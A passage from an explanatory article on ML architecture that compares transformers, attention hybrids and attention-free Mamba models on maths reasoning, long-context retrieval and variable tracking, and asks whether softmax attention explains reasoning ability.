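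The hybrid is slightly behind on every reasoning score in the first two rows. The AIME has 30 questions a year, so the gaps there amount to about one question, and the two models' examples of written reasoning also differed a little. A larger gap appeared after a third stage, which trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers. The transformer then scored 23.5 on AIME 2024 and 20.4 on AIME 2025, while the hybrid scored 10.1 and 10.2. Merrill and colleagues suspect that the training data, taken from Olmo 3, suited the hybrid less well. They also found that the hybrid's scores depended heavily on numerical settings. But the gap could also mean that attention matters more for this kind of reasoning than the first two stages suggest.

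Their comparison stops before reinforcement learning. *Scaling Linear Attention with Sparse State Expansion* (2025) includes that stage for another hybrid, whose maths results were comparable to those of an identically trained transformer. Researchers can also replace attention layers after training. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) converted Alibaba's Qwen3-4B into a hybrid with full attention in a quarter of its layers. After further training, the hybrid scored 91.0% on a set of 500 MATH problems and 50.0% on AIME 2024. AIME scores collapsed with two other conversion methods, so success depends on the method used.

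Hybrids are also in practical use now. Qwen3.5, which Jiang and Zhai used for their training experiment, combines attention with GDN layers. Its 27-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the smallest Horn problems.

### Models without attention

Models with no attention layers provide a stricter test, but the comparisons are less well controlled. *Scaling Reasoning without Attention* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Mamba model scored 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 24.6% on AIME 2025, better than the transformers and hybrids of similar size in the paper's comparison. The model had its own training method, so its lead doesn't show that Mamba reasons better than attention, but a model can evidently solve some competition maths problems without attention.

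In matched training runs, Merrill and colleagues compared how well small models predict the right answers to maths, programming and general questions. They measured the error in bits per byte, so lower is better. At about a billion parameters, the hybrid scored best at 0.669, followed by a model made only of GDN layers at 0.677, the transformer at 0.682, and a model made of Mamba-2 layers at 0.718. The differences are small and the models vary somewhat in size, but these results still make it hard to argue that softmax attention is what makes such problems learnable.

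Falcon Mamba, an older model without attention, solved only 57.1% of school maths problems, compared with 75.2% for Olmo 3 7B and 74.3% for the hybrid. It is the same size as Olmo 3 7B and was trained on the same number of tokens, but its data and design also differ, so the lack of attention may not be the only reason for its lower score.

### Looking things up

Falcon Mamba does far worse when it has to find information in a long text. On RULER, which tests this, it scored 68.2% with 4,000 tokens and 4.7% with 32,000. The hybrid scored 92.7% and 86.4%, slightly below Olmo 3 at the shorter length and well above it at the longer one. A fixed-size state can't keep every detail of a text, and a few attention layers make up for that. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) varied the mix of linear and full attention. Recall was between 0.1 and 0.35 without full attention and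 rose to about 0.42, the level of a full transformer, when one layer in four used full attention. The models' general ability to predict text hardly changed.

Without attention, the network width a task requires can grow much faster than the task itself. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) looked for the narrowest network that could find earlier information by its content. A width of 8 to 16 was always enough for transformers. The width Mamba-2 needed quadrupled each time the task doubled in size, from 128 at one task size to 8,192 at eight times that size.

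Softmax attention has a clear advantage in retrieval. Deduction from a text needs retrieval, since a model has to find a premise before using it, but the ability isn't specific to reasoning. Looking up a telephone number requires it too. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that in hybrid models, the linear-attention layers build the query and the softmax layers carry out the lookup. Deciding what to look for is arguably closer to reasoning than fetching it, and in these models it happens largely outside softmax attention.

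Recurrent layers have their own advantage in keeping track of changes. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks to read programs that repeatedly reassign the values of five variables, then give the value of one of them. The GDN network and the hybrid remained nearly perfect as the programs got longer, while the transformer's accuracy fell rapidly. When the variables also pointed to entries in a long list, only the hybrid still answered correctly.

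They also prove that, with enough blank tokens, a hybrid of attention and recurrence can evaluate any nested formula of "and" and "or" in a single pass. Neither attention nor recurrence can do so alone, unless two complexity classes that most theorists believe to be different are the same. If attention were the logic operator in a transformer, we would least expect it to need recurrence for this task.

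Greater theoretical power may not be why hybrids learn faster, though. GDN can track such changes reliably only because it can flip the sign of stored entries. When Merrill and colleagues removed this ability, the small networks got much worse at following the variables, but the language models learned from ordinary text just as efficiently. Chen's explanation has the same problem, because it also relies on what an operation could do to explain good performance.

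Defenders of the logical reading can reply that a GDN layer's output is still a weighted sum of earlier value vectors, with weights that depend on the queries, the keys and the tokens in between. In the Join-Chain paper's terms, this is another soft "there is some y", and the lack of a softmax removes one obstacle to reading it that way. The hybrids therefore don't provide a comparison between a logical network and an illogical one. But if the reading fits full attention and its replacements equally well, it can't explain why one is better at finding a fact and the other at following a sequence of changes.
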